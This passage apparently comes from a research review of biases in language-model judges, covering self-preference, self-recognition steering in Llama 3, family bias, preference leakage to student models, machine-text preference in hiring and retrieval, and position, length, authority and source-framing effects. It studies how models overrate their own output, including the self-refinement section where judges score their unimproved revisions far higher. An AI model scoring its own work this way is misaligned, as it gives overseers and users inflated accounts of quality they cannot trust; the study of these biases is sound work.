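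Asking a model which text it wrote always leaves this ambiguity, so Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, looked at the model's internal activity. They first tested whether the chat version of Llama 3 8B could tell its own writing from people's when shown single texts from four collections. Its accuracy ranged from 52% to 66%, significantly better than chance on three of the four. The base version, which has only learned to predict text, scored between 48.5% and 50.3%. They concluded that the chat model learned to recognise its own output in the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

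Perplexity doesn't explain this result, at least for Llama. On one collection, Llama assigned lower perplexity to its own text than to the human text in 99% of pairs, so it could have identified its own text almost perfectly by choosing the one with lower perplexity. But its claims of authorship were practically uncorrelated with perplexity there (−0.04), and no correlation in any of the comparisons exceeded 0.16.

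As a model reads, each of its layers updates a long list of numbers for every word. Ackerman and Panickssery took 290 pairs in which Llama had correctly claimed its own text and denied writing a person's, and calculated the average difference between the lists for the two texts. This difference is a direction they could add to the model's numbers or subtract from them. Adding it in the middle layers made Llama claim nearly any text, and subtracting it made Llama deny nearly any text. Removing the direction altogether cut claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%. At the layer where it worked best, adding the direction had no effect on an unrelated yes-or-no task, so it doesn't simply make the model say yes.

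They also tried adding the direction only to the words of the text the model was reading, not to its answer. Llama then tended to claim that text as its own, even when it had to choose between two texts. The direction can therefore change how the model reads a text as well as what it answers.

The direction may represent something closer to "written like a chat assistant" than to "my text", especially since the contrasting texts were all written by people. The passages most aligned with it were cheerful and conversational, while those most opposed to it were unpleasant or technical. When Ackerman and Panickssery made all texts the same length, Llama lost most or all of its ability to distinguish its own writing from that of other chat models. They measured only claims of authorship, so the experiment doesn't show whether the direction affects judgements of quality.

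### Training a judge to claim another model's text

In the 2024 fine-tuning experiments, training a model to recognise its own text strengthened its preference for that text. St. Amand and colleagues added a test in which they trained a model to identify another model's text as its own. If a judge favours whatever text it believes is its own, this training should shift its preference to the other model's text.

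Two models trained to claim another model's text as their own then ranked that text higher. After GPT-oss-20B learned to claim the output of Qwen 3.0 30B, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher on average on AlpacaEval. Qwen learned to claim the output of GPT-oss-120B and then ranked it 0.33 places higher. When the two models learned to recognise their own text instead, GPT-oss-20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher and Qwen ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained only to recognise its own text, ranked its own answers lower in five of seven versions.

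This experiment rules out the idea that training only makes a judge better at noticing style, without changing which style it favours. But the models may still be answering the question they were trained on, which is also an objection to the 2024 experiments. GPT-oss-20B learned to pick Qwen's text when asked about authorship, and may have kept picking it when asked for a ranking. After training on single texts with yes-or-no answers, which is less likely to teach a habit of picking one text over another, GPT-oss-20B ranked its own answers only 0.14 places higher. Qwen, though, ranked its own 0.37 places higher, nearly as large a rise as after training on pairs.

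A useful control would train the judge to pick the same Qwen answers but describe them neutrally, for example as "text from source B". If those answers then rose just as far in the ranking, the rise wouldn't require the judge to believe that it had written them.

### Replacing two words

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) disguised the judge's own answers instead of training the judge. Their judges read a long passage, a multiple-choice question and two answers, each with a short explanation. In the relevant cases, the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right. An outside model replaced two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms.

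All five main judges chose their own wrong answers less often after the change, and their self-recognition fell too. The table shows the figures, in percent, for four additional judges. The recognition columns cover all cases, including those where the judge's answer was right.

| Judge | Own wrong answer chosen, original | After replacement | Own answer identified, original | After replacement |
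|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 73.2 | 66.5 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 71.2 | 67.8 | 67.0 | 65.9 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 71.7 | 68.6 | 76.2 | 72.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.2 | 42.8 |

Worse writing is unlikely to explain why the altered answers lost support from the judges that had written them. Mahbub and Feng hired 30 people to compare 500 pairs of original and altered answers, with five people judging each pair, and found no difference in quality. The altered answers also lost less support among judges that had written neither of the answers they were comparing.

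Familiarity could also produce this result. Mahbub and Feng took the idea of swapping in synonyms from programs that detect machine-written text by making small changes and measuring how much the perplexity rises, which is most for the model that wrote the text. A synonym therefore makes an answer both less recognisable and less familiar to the model that wrote it, and the experiment can't show which change matters.

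Mistral Small fits the recognition explanation poorly. It identified its own answers only 8.3% of the time, yet chose them in 73.2% of the cases where they were wrong. Its preference also fell the most of the four models, although its recognition rate was already too low to fall much. A model might recognise its text without being able to report it, but then asking the model would not test the explanation.

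Mahbub and Feng found a similar result in code. They had another model restyle faulty programs written by Llama 3.3 70B without changing the programs' output. When Llama judged its programs against GPT-3.5's, it correctly chose GPT-3.5's in 22.7% of cases before the restyling and 54.5% after. It identified its own code about 14% of the time both before and after. There are only about 22 such cases, but Llama's preference for its own code fell sharply in them without a fall in measured recognition.

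### When the style is the same and the content differs

Style does not seem to be the whole cause of self-preference. Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. They expected self-preference to fall further, but the judges recognised their own answers more often and chose their own wrong answers more often than with the original texts.

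Mahbub and Feng conclude that the judge was now choosing the answer it agreed with. The judge had treated the wrong answer as correct when writing it, and still did when judging. This is evidence that self-preference doesn't depend on style alone, whether the judge recognises the style as its own or finds it familiar. It also means that asking a model "Which one did you write?" can test which answer it believes is correct, because the model can solve the problem again to work out which answer it probably gave.

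Shared belief explains why a preference remains, but not why it grew. If style had contributed to the original preference, removing its effect should have lowered the total. Paraphrasing may have weakened the explanation in the rival answer, and the quality checks that Mahbub and Feng describe might not have caught this because they mainly concern synonyms. The disagreement between two answers may also be easier to notice when they share a style.

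Rewriting doesn't always have this effect. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reports that Chen, Wang and colleagues cut self-preference by a third to a half by putting both answers into one style.

To test style against belief, Mahbub and Feng swapped the explanations. The judge saw its original choice with the rival's explanation, and the rival's correct option with an explanation the judge had written. The three stronger judges, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, moved towards the correct option when it came with their own explanation, so something in the explanation could outweigh their original choice. The two weaker judges, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, held to their wrong option more firmly when it came with the rival's explanation.

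Żatuchin's reanalysis of two earlier studies also suggests that content plays a role. In one of the studies, five models chose between two descriptions of the same product, paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a model. After adjusting for how attractive each model's text was and how much each judge liked model-written text in general, Żatuchin found that judges chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6).

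In the other study, four models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a collection and one written by a model. The models relied on their own passages about 15 points more than expected. Żatuchin notes that a model's own passage repeats what the model already believes, so the effects of authorship and agreement can't be separated in this study. The difference between the two studies fits an explanation based on shared beliefs, though this one tested only four models, and models of the same family relied on each other's passages almost as much as on their own.

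### Telling the judge who the author is

None of these experiments named the author, and the judge may not have inferred who it was. The 2024 label-swap experiment did name an author, but a name such as "GPT-4" also carries a reputation. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed both the reputation and the writing style.

Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were given a list of 200 one-sentence story constraints, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model chose the 20 most useful for a single story, and did this 30 times, which produced 300 sets. The models wrote none of the sentences, so the sets carried no trace of their wording. Even so, a simple program that compared each set with the others identified the model that had chosen it in 50.7% of cases, compared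 with 10% for guessing.

The same ten models then scored every set from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, how much the constraints depended on each other, and whether the story was worth telling. When the sets were unlabelled, seven judges gave their own sets a higher average mark than other models' sets. The difference was 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6, 0.86 for GPT-5.5 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.7. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B marked its own sets 0.90 points lower than other models' sets, and Grok 4.3 marked its own 0.67 lower.

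Much of this reflects quality, since nearly every judge gave Kimi's sets high marks. Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.18 points in a regression that allowed for each judge's severity and the quality of each model's sets. It fell to 0.003 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06) when they excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had put at least 81% of their marks on two neighbouring scores in every category. A judge that gives everything about the same mark will overrate weak sets, whether they are its own or another model's.

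The judges differ widely around the average. In a version of the analysis that included all ten judges and allowed each its own leaning, the leanings had a standard deviation of 0.41 points. The judges therefore share no detectable self-preference, but some may still favour or disfavour their own sets considerably.

For the labelled test, Chae and colleagues found 40 pairs of sets for each judge, one by the judge and one by another model. The judge had given both sets in each pair nearly equal marks in the blind test. It then scored each set separately under each of two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model", with three repetitions of each. The table shows the mean marks.

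| Who made the selection | Label: "your own selection" | Label: "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the mark by about 0.43 points, whether it was true or false. The effect was largest for originality and mutual dependence (0.53 and 0.57) and smaller for coherence and being worth telling (0.29 and 0.32). The similar effects of true and false labels add nothing to the blind result, because matching the pairs by the judge's own blind marks had already removed any difference that real authorship made.

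All ten judges gave higher marks to sets labelled as their own than to sets labelled as another model's. Compared with their blind marks, six judges raised their marks for "own" sets and lowered them for the others. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their marks for "own" sets, by 0.28 and 0.44 points respectively. GPT-5.5 only lowered its marks for the others, by 0.34 points. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its marks for both, but less for "own" sets.

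High marks under the self label may reflect consistency with a past decision rather than a preference for the judge's own text, because the prompt described the constraints as ones the judge had chosen earlier "as most useful for writing a single fictional narrative". The lower marks under "another language model" may similarly come from low expectations of language models in general. A third label, such as "a person's selection", would help to test that.

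Chae and colleagues repeated the labelled test with 90 research proposals, which another model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the self label raised the overall mark by 0.20 points and the novelty mark by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility mark by 0.12. The overall effect was about 2% of the scale's range, compared with 7% for the story constraints. The drop in feasibility is hard to explain as simple favouritism. Perhaps the label changes what kind of proposal the judge expects.

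They also argue that their blind test counts against familiarity, since each judge should find its own characteristic choices the most familiar. That argument is weak because a model may consistently choose a constraint for a story without finding its wording any more predictable. Other authors wrote the sentences, which appeared in shuffled order in the prompt, and the researchers did not measure perplexity. The blind test does show that having made a selection is not enough to produce a general preference for it.

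### Which explanations fit together

The four explanations are compatible, and none alone explains all the results. Labels can't explain self-preference in blind tests, and nearly all tests in this field are blind. Familiarity can't explain why a label changes the mark given to an identical set. Neither familiarity nor recognition of style explains why judges favoured their own wrong answers more once both answers had the same style.

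Where answers can be right or wrong, the best-supported explanation is that the judge shares the beliefs and mistakes behind the text. This doesn't require the judge to recognise the text as its own. Wording seems to have a smaller effect, since replacing two words made the four additional judges choose wrong answers only about three to seven points less often. It is still unknown whether that effect comes from recognition or familiarity.

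Chae and colleagues suggest that recognising its own text may affect a judge through the same mechanism as seeing that text labelled as its own. The effect in a blind test would probably be small. Suppose a judge takes 60% of its own sets and 40% of other models' sets to be its own, and that this belief changes its marks by 0.43 points, as a label does. The average difference in marks would be (0.60 − 0.40) × 0.43, or about 0.09 points, which would be hard to detect when individual judges' leanings vary by 0.4.

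To separate the explanations, an experiment would have to vary author, familiarity and content independently. It could start with questions that the judge got wrong and a rival model got right. For each question, the researchers would collect two versions of the judge's wrong answer with the same argument, one in the judge's words and one in another model's. They would keep only the pairs with equal perplexity for the judge. The judge would then compare each version with the rival's correct answer, without labels.

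If the judge chose both versions equally often, shared mistakes and familiarity would be enough to explain its preference. If it chose its own version more often, something else about its text would matter, and recognition would be the main candidate. Labelling the same pairs with true and false authors would then show how much a stated author changes the verdict. The same-answer comparison by Roytburg and colleagues matched only the final answers, so the arguments and perplexity could still differ.

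## Favouring related models and machine-written text

A judge that favours familiar wording, or makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote an answer, can also be expected to favour text from other models that resemble it. Family bias is a preference for text from models of the same company or model line. Preference leakage is a preference for a model trained on the output of the judge or of a related model. The broadest preference is for machine-written text over human-written text, whichever model produced it. This can arise just because the judge and the model that wrote the text are both language models.

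### Models of the same family

As with self-preference, differences in quality can make a fair judge look biased towards its own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this distortion can be. Judges from four families compared responses by the same families to 194 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. If the winner changed with the order, each response scored 0.5.

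The Qwen judge gave Qwen's responses an average of 0.620 and the other families' 0.460, so it looked strongly biased. The Yi judge gave Yi's responses 0.497 and the others' 0.501, so it looked fair. But the other judges also rated Qwen's responses high and Yi's low. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared different judges' scores for the same family's responses, and the Qwen and Yi judges turned out to favour their own families equally:

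| Family | Score from its own judge | Average from the other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 |

All four differences are statistically significant, but they overstate each judge's bias towards its own family. A judge can support one family more only by supporting others less, so when the Gemma, Qwen and Yi judges favour their own families, they lower Llama's average. Even an unbiased Llama judge would then seem to favour Llama. If each judge takes support equally from the other three families, the published differences correspond to biases of about 0.07 for Gemma, 0.06 for Qwen and Yi, and only 0.01 for Llama.

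Blind human verdicts on 248 of the pairs did not explain the effect, although the two annotators agreed only moderately. How familiar the text was to the judge explained more of it. The judges gave each word or word fragment in their own family's text a typical probability of about 0.50, compared with 0.25 for other families' text. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues caution that the 61% is not the share of the effect that familiarity causes, because a judge may find text predictable for the same reasons it finds it good.

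They also state that no judge compared its own text. But the panel has a large and a small model from each family, and both sizes judged the same responses in different runs. Unless models outside the panel wrote those responses, some judges graded their own text.

Newer and larger judges favour related models less consistently. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 judged explanations by agents built on several models. On one measure, each judge scored its own family's agent five or six points out of 100 higher than the other judge did. On another, the Gemini judge gave the GPT agent ten points more than the GPT judge did. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters favoured Qwen's feedback 2.78% less than the other judges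 did.

Related models can also miss the same errors. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) gave judges misleading cues, such as a false appeal to authority. With such a cue, Qwen2.5 72B was right in 66.5% of cases, and a review within the same family raised this only to 74.0%. A review by GPT-4o worked better on three of the four kinds of cue.

### Judging a model's students

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a bias that can arise when a developer trains a student model on answers written by a teacher model, then uses the teacher or a related model to judge the student. The judge may reward the student for any habits of style and format it picked up from the teacher.

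Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as teachers. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained two students on each teacher's answers, one based on Mistral 7B and one on Qwen2.5 14B. Both starting models had been trained only to predict text, which reduced the risk that they had already learned from another model's answers. The teachers then judged pairs of students on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions, and on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2.0.

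For each student, the researchers compared the win rate from its own teacher with the average of the win rates from both teachers:

leakage score = (own teacher's win rate − average of both) / average of both

They then averaged the two students' scores. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons according to GPT-4o and 40% according to Gemini. GPT-4o's figure is 10 points above the 50% average, so the student's score is 10 / 50, or 20%. Without ties, Gemini's student gets the same score.

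For the Mistral students, the score was 23.6% between GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% between Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% between GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed the same pattern, with 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7% respectively. A score near 24% means two evenly matched students would each win about 62% of the comparisons judged by their own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other teacher.

The formula measures how much two judges disagree, so it can't show which one is biased. Every large score here involves Gemini. The results would look much the same if Gemini alone favoured its students, or if GPT-4o and Llama had similar tastes and had taught their students similar habits.

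The leakage score also depends on how evenly matched the students are. If one student wins 90% of comparisons according to its own teacher and 80% according to the other, the score is about 20%. If it wins 55% and 45%, the score is 10%, although the teachers disagree by ten points in both cases.

Li and colleagues varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data, using Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

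| Relationship | How they tested it | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | The teacher judges its own student | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | The student writes answers that train a new student, which the original teacher judges | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | As above, with different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, close version | GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judge | 8.9% |
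| Same family, distant version | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judge | 2.8% |

The effect was almost as strong after an extra generation of training, but much weaker when a model related to the teacher judged the student. The score fell to 5.2% when the teachers only chose between pairs of answers and the students learned from those choices. Students seem to pick up more of what a judge rewards by copying its text than by learning from its choices.

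### Favouritism or a shared standard

A teacher model that rates thorough answers highly will also write them, and its student will learn to do the same. The teacher may then rate the student highly just because it is applying the same standard consistently. The leakage score doesn't measure whether that standard is good, because it compares judges only with each other.

Two further tests suggest that part of this favouritism is undeserved. Another model rewrote the answers to remove features of style, format or wording while keeping the content. Removing style cut the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0% between GPT and Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% between Llama and Gemini. Surface features therefore affect the score, though readers may reasonably value some of them, such as a clear layout.

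The other test used human verdicts. Li and colleagues collected pairs of answers in which one came from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. They calculated how often GPT-4 chose the related model's answer when people preferred the other one, and subtracted how often it did the opposite. The difference was 17.8 points, so GPT-4 favoured these models more than people did. This is better evidence of bias than a disagreement between two judges, but it doesn't show that the related models' training caused the bias.

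Preference leakage is hard to detect because developers rarely disclose which models wrote their training data. Asking the judge doesn't help much. When three judge models tried to identify answers from students trained on their output, their accuracy ranged from 30% to 53%. A small classifier trained on the students' answers identified the right student 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The answers contain traces of the teacher models that the teachers can't reliably detect, so the preference probably doesn't depend on recognition.

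Mixing the teacher's answers with other training data reduces leakage but does not remove it. Li and colleagues tested mixes in which the teacher's answers made up 10% to 70% of the data. Leakage rose with that share, and they found no threshold below which it disappeared.

### Machine-written descriptions

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), the study Żatuchin reanalysed, tested whether models favour machine-written descriptions of products, papers and films even when they are not asked to judge the writing. On average, the models chose the machine-written version more often than people did.

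The preference for machine-written text was strongest for products. By Żatuchin's count, all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones in 77% to 95% of trials, while people did so in 36%. This gap of 41 to 59 points is far larger than any preference the models showed for their own descriptions. The same data show no sign that models favour text from related models, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose each other's text slightly less often than expected. However, two models from one maker are too few for a useful test.

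*AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the study, explains why the researchers call the product result a bias. GPT-4 reduced each human description to a list of facts, and the models wrote new descriptions from that list. The researchers then asked the models which product to recommend. A model that prefers the machine-written version is treating how a description is written as evidence about the product, which Laurito and colleagues compare to a halo effect. They acknowledge that models might instead be better than people at choosing products and notice useful signals that people miss.

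The evidence is weaker for academic papers. In the early version, human research assistants also chose GPT-4's abstracts over the originals 60% of the time, so those abstracts may have been better. Laurito and colleagues describe this comparison as preliminary.

They also warn that access to a good model could become a "tax" on taking part in a market. If buyers or employers let models choose, sellers and applicants would have to pay for machine-written descriptions to compete on equal terms.

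### Résumés

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested this concern with 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common. Each résumé opened with a short summary of the applicant, which the researchers replaced with one that a model wrote from the rest of the résumé. A judge then saw only the original and new summaries and chose the stronger one.

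The larger models had a reported self-preference of 67% to 82% after controlling for quality. Each figure is the share of times a model chose its own summary minus the share of times it chose the human one. GPT-4o's 82% therefore means it chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%.

The quality controls include length, word complexity, tone, grammar and overlap with the rest of the résumé. These are only rough signs of quality, since two summaries that are similar on these measures can differ a lot in clarity. Xu, Li and Jiang therefore also hired 18 people to compare summaries, and collected 90 judgements for each pair of sources. The three models tested this way still tended to choose their own summaries when people preferred the human-written ones.

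Results between rival models were inconsistent. Before quality controls, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 28 points, and GPT-4o also favoured DeepSeek's, by 39. GPT-4o favoured its own summaries over Llama 3.3 70B's by 45 points, while Llama showed almost no preference between the two. With human verdicts as the reference, none of the preferences between models was statistically significant.

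This casts doubt on calling the main result "self-preference". To show that GPT-4o favours its own summaries in particular, the researchers would also need to measure how often it chooses DeepSeek's summaries over human ones. If it does so about 90% of the time, applicants gain by using any capable model, without guessing which one the employer uses. The inconsistent results between rivals and the shared preference for machine-written text in Laurito and colleagues' data make that fairly likely.

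To estimate the effect on hiring, the researchers simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool contained two versions of five candidates, one with a summary written by a human and one with a summary written by the judge, and the judge picked four to interview. Averaged across three judges, applicants with the judge's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

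The size of that advantage depends on what "60% more likely" means. If it is an ordinary ratio, the machine-written versions got about 2.5 of the four places. But elsewhere in the paper "more likely" means a difference between two shares, which would give them 3.2. In either case, the simulation matches each applicant with a copy of the same person, which makes style decisive. Real applicants also differ in experience, so style would matter less.

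Xu, Li and Jiang tested two remedies. In the first, they instructed the judge to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the text. In the second, they had the judge vote alongside two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, which showed little self-preference.

| Self-preference over human text | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 82% | 79% | 72% |
| Instruction to ignore the source | 61% | 30% | 60% |
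| Vote with two small models | 30% | 23% | 29% |

The instruction worked well only for Llama. The vote reduced self-preference much more, but most of that reduction would have occurred even if the two small models had chosen at random. They would have outvoted the main judge a quarter of the time, halving its preference to about 41% for GPT-4o, 40% for Llama and 36% for DeepSeek. A lower self-preference score therefore doesn't show that the panel chose better summaries.

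### Search systems

Search systems that don't generate text can also favour machine-written text. A neural retriever turns a query and each passage into lists of numbers, then ranks the passages by how closely their numbers match the query's. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections containing human-written passages and machine-written versions with the same meaning.

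The score is the human-written share of the top five results minus the machine-written share, with higher places counting more. If machine-written passages take first, third and fifth place, the score is about −0.28. The five retrievers trained on examples of relevant passages scored below zero on every collection, from −0.01 to −0.34. The other eight had mixed results, and one of them, SimCSE, favoured human text on 13 of the 14 collections.

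Huang and colleagues then trained three of the other retrievers on a large set of queries paired with passages that people had marked as relevant. On that set's own collection, SimCSE's score fell from 0.384 to −0.053. They describe the shift towards machine text as consistent, but their tables show it in 34 of 42 cases. In the other eight, scores moved the other way by small or moderate amounts.

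They trace the preference to the training examples. Passages that people had marked as relevant tended to have lower perplexity and slightly more specific words than the rest of the collection, and so did machine-written passages. A retriever that learns to treat these features as signs of relevance will also rank machine text higher. Each feature correlated only very weakly with the retrievers' scores, so they are probably only part of the explanation. Still, the training experiment shows that a preference for machine text can come from human labels, even when the retriever is unrelated to the model that wrote the text.

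Older retrieval systems that match keywords vary in whether they prefer human or machine-written text, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

### When a model approves its own revisions

A scoring error matters more when a model uses its own scores to decide what to keep. In self-refinement, a model writes a draft, criticises it and revises it, then keeps the revision only if it gives the revision a higher score. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) repeated this for ten rounds with six models on translation, mathematics and writing sentences using required words.

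In one example, GPT-4 mistranslated a Yoruba sentence about mice that used to have diabetes but no longer do, writing that four rats without diabetes had developed it. It then revised the translation twice, changing "At this point" to "Currently" and then to "Presently", but the main error remained. On a scale from 0 (perfect) to −25 (worst), a human rater gave the draft −11 and the two revisions −12 and −11. GPT-4 gave the same three versions −11, −10 and 0.

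A graduate student rated 50 such translations by each of three models before and after the ten rounds. GPT-4's average overestimate rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, although their translations had not measurably improved. GPT-3.5's rose only from 19.6 to 21.9, perhaps because it was already near the 25-point limit.

The overestimate can grow even if the model has no preference for its own text. Suppose that every version of a text deserves 70 points, and the model's scores are sometimes too high and sometimes too low:

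| Round | Deserved score | Model's score | Kept? | Error in the score of the kept version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 70 | 70 | Yes | 0 |
| 1 | 70 | 67 | No | 0 |
| 2 | 70 | 75 | Yes | 5 |
| 3 | 70 | 72 | No | 5 |
| 4 | 70 | 79 | Yes | 9 |

The rule keeps the versions that the model overrates most. If the scoring errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points, the version kept after ten rounds will be overrated by about 8 points on average. This can explain why the overestimate grows, but not why it was already large for the first drafts. That initial overestimate may reflect self-preference, or the models may overrate any translation from a language they know poorly. To tell these explanations apart, Xu, Zhu and colleagues would have needed the models' scores for other models' translations.

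Self-refinement can also improve the output. On the task with required words, GPT-3.5 included all of them in about 2% of its first attempts and 20% by the fifth round. The scores it gave itself rose much faster, and actual improvement then stalled.

### When a model trains on text it has approved

Training a model on a judge's choices can amplify a small preference. Suppose half of a model's answers use bullet points, and they are no better or worse than the rest. A judge approves 60% of the bulleted answers and 40% of the others, and the model trains on the approved answers. If the model reproduces the mix it was trained on, 60% of its answers will have bullets after one round, 69% after two and 88% after five. The judge's preference stays the same, but its effect compounds because each round starts from the mix the previous round produced.

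Some training methods build the preference into the reward. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a training loop in which a response's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. Training then makes likely responses even more likely. This should help when the model's most likely answer is correct, but it would also reinforce confident mistakes.

Research from 2025 and 2026 supports separate parts of this loop better than the whole. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five high-quality reward models were biased towards the styles of particular models, so such preferences can enter training through the reward. The inheritance experiments by Li and colleagues show that a preference can pass through two generations of student models. The preference did not grow (it was 24% after one generation and 19% to 22% after two),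 but no judge selected the training answers between generations. A direct test would have a judge select the training answers over several rounds and have people rate the answers after each round.

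## Order, length, source and values as influences on a verdict

A judge can also favour a text for reasons other than that it or a related model wrote it. Its verdict may depend on the order of the options, a famous institution's name on a document, or a statement in the prompt about what will happen to the winner. Researchers can test many of these influences more cleanly than self-preference, because they can change one line and leave the rest of the text alone.

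### Position

Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 models choose between two people in 24 situations. Half of the situations benefited the person chosen (a promotion, a mortgage) and half harmed them (a layoff, an eviction). In the favourable situations, the models chose the first-listed person in 57.2% of about 24,000 decisions.

Rozado's result is unlikely to be due to the better document happening to come first more often. That could have happened because Rozado swapped the gender labels between the two documents but left the documents in place. But even if all 20 models saw the same 600 pairs and always agreed on the winner, luck would typically change the first document's share of wins by only about two percentage points.

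The order effect was weak or absent in the unfavourable situations. This is odd, because a habit of naming the first person would appear in favourable and unfavourable situations alike, and a better first impression would make models lay off the second person more often. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) may explain part of this. In its tests, models favoured the first option when the options were good and a later one when they were poor, so a mixture of strong and weak files could hide the effect. With three options, models favoured the middle one. The usual correction is to show each pair in both orders, so a judge that sees three answers needs a full rotation, with each answer appearing in every position.

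### Length, polish and cited authority

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) credits Saito and colleagues (2023) and Park and colleagues (2024) with showing that judges prefer longer answers of similar quality. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, with and without an instruction to try hard. The instruction made the essays 17 words longer on average and the incident reports 66 words longer. The association between the difference in word count and the judging panel's choice was 0.20 for essays and grant abstracts, and 0.26 for incident reports.

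That modest link doesn't establish a bias, because the extra effort also improved the essays in other ways. A separate model rated their arguments as deeper, for example, and depth was also associated with the panel's choice (0.12). For translations, where the source text largely fixes the length, word count was not among the features that both changed with effort and were associated with the panel's choice.

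The effect of a confident tone is harder to isolate. Replacing "may reduce" with "reduces" changes the claim as well as the tone, so either change could explain a judge's higher mark. The nearest recent evidence is about polish. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes judges rewarding clean structure and descriptive comments in code while missing faults in how the code would run. In one case the judge gave 4 out of 5 and a human expert gave 2. In another, an agent correctly flagged a contract clause that imposed a three-year lock-in, but the judge failed the agent for overlooking a punctuation error. These cases were selected, so they don't show how common such errors are.

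Cited authority can have a large effect on a model's verdict. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) compared models' accuracy before and after misleading cues were added. Affiliations such as Google DeepMind or MIT lowered accuracy by as much as 32.5%, for Gemini 3 Pro. Signs of popularity, such as "12k+ GitHub stars", lowered it by 8.0% to 25.5%, depending on the model. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 8.0% when only the position changed. Sales figures and affiliations carry some information, but the fall in accuracy shows that the models gave them more weight than the better evidence in the same prompt.

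*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers 12 influences on a verdict, including length and authority, and finds that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet are highly susceptible to several of them.

### The same statement from a different author

An author's nationality is almost no evidence of whether a statement is right, although an affiliation at least suggests expertise. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 short statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement on a scale from 0% to 100%. It did this ten times per statement, once with no author named and nine times with a different author named each time, for a total of 192,000 ratings across the four models.

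When no author was named, average agreement was mostly above 90%. Agreement fell for all four models when the stated author was "a person from China", and it fell most for the Chinese model, DeepSeek Reasoner, by 6.2 points on average. On politically sensitive topics, DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement fell by 24.4 points, Grok 2's by 14.2 and o3-mini's by 2.6. Mistral's fell by 4.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

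Whether an author's nationality raises or lowers a model's agreement with a statement depends on the topic as well as the model. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek and Mistral agreed about one point more when the author was Chinese and slightly less when the author was American. On environmental topics, Chinese authorship had no visible effect. On healthcare, the models agreed less with statements attributed to American authors, and Grok 2 showed the largest drop. Its agreement with one statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author was changed from "a person" to "a person from the USA".

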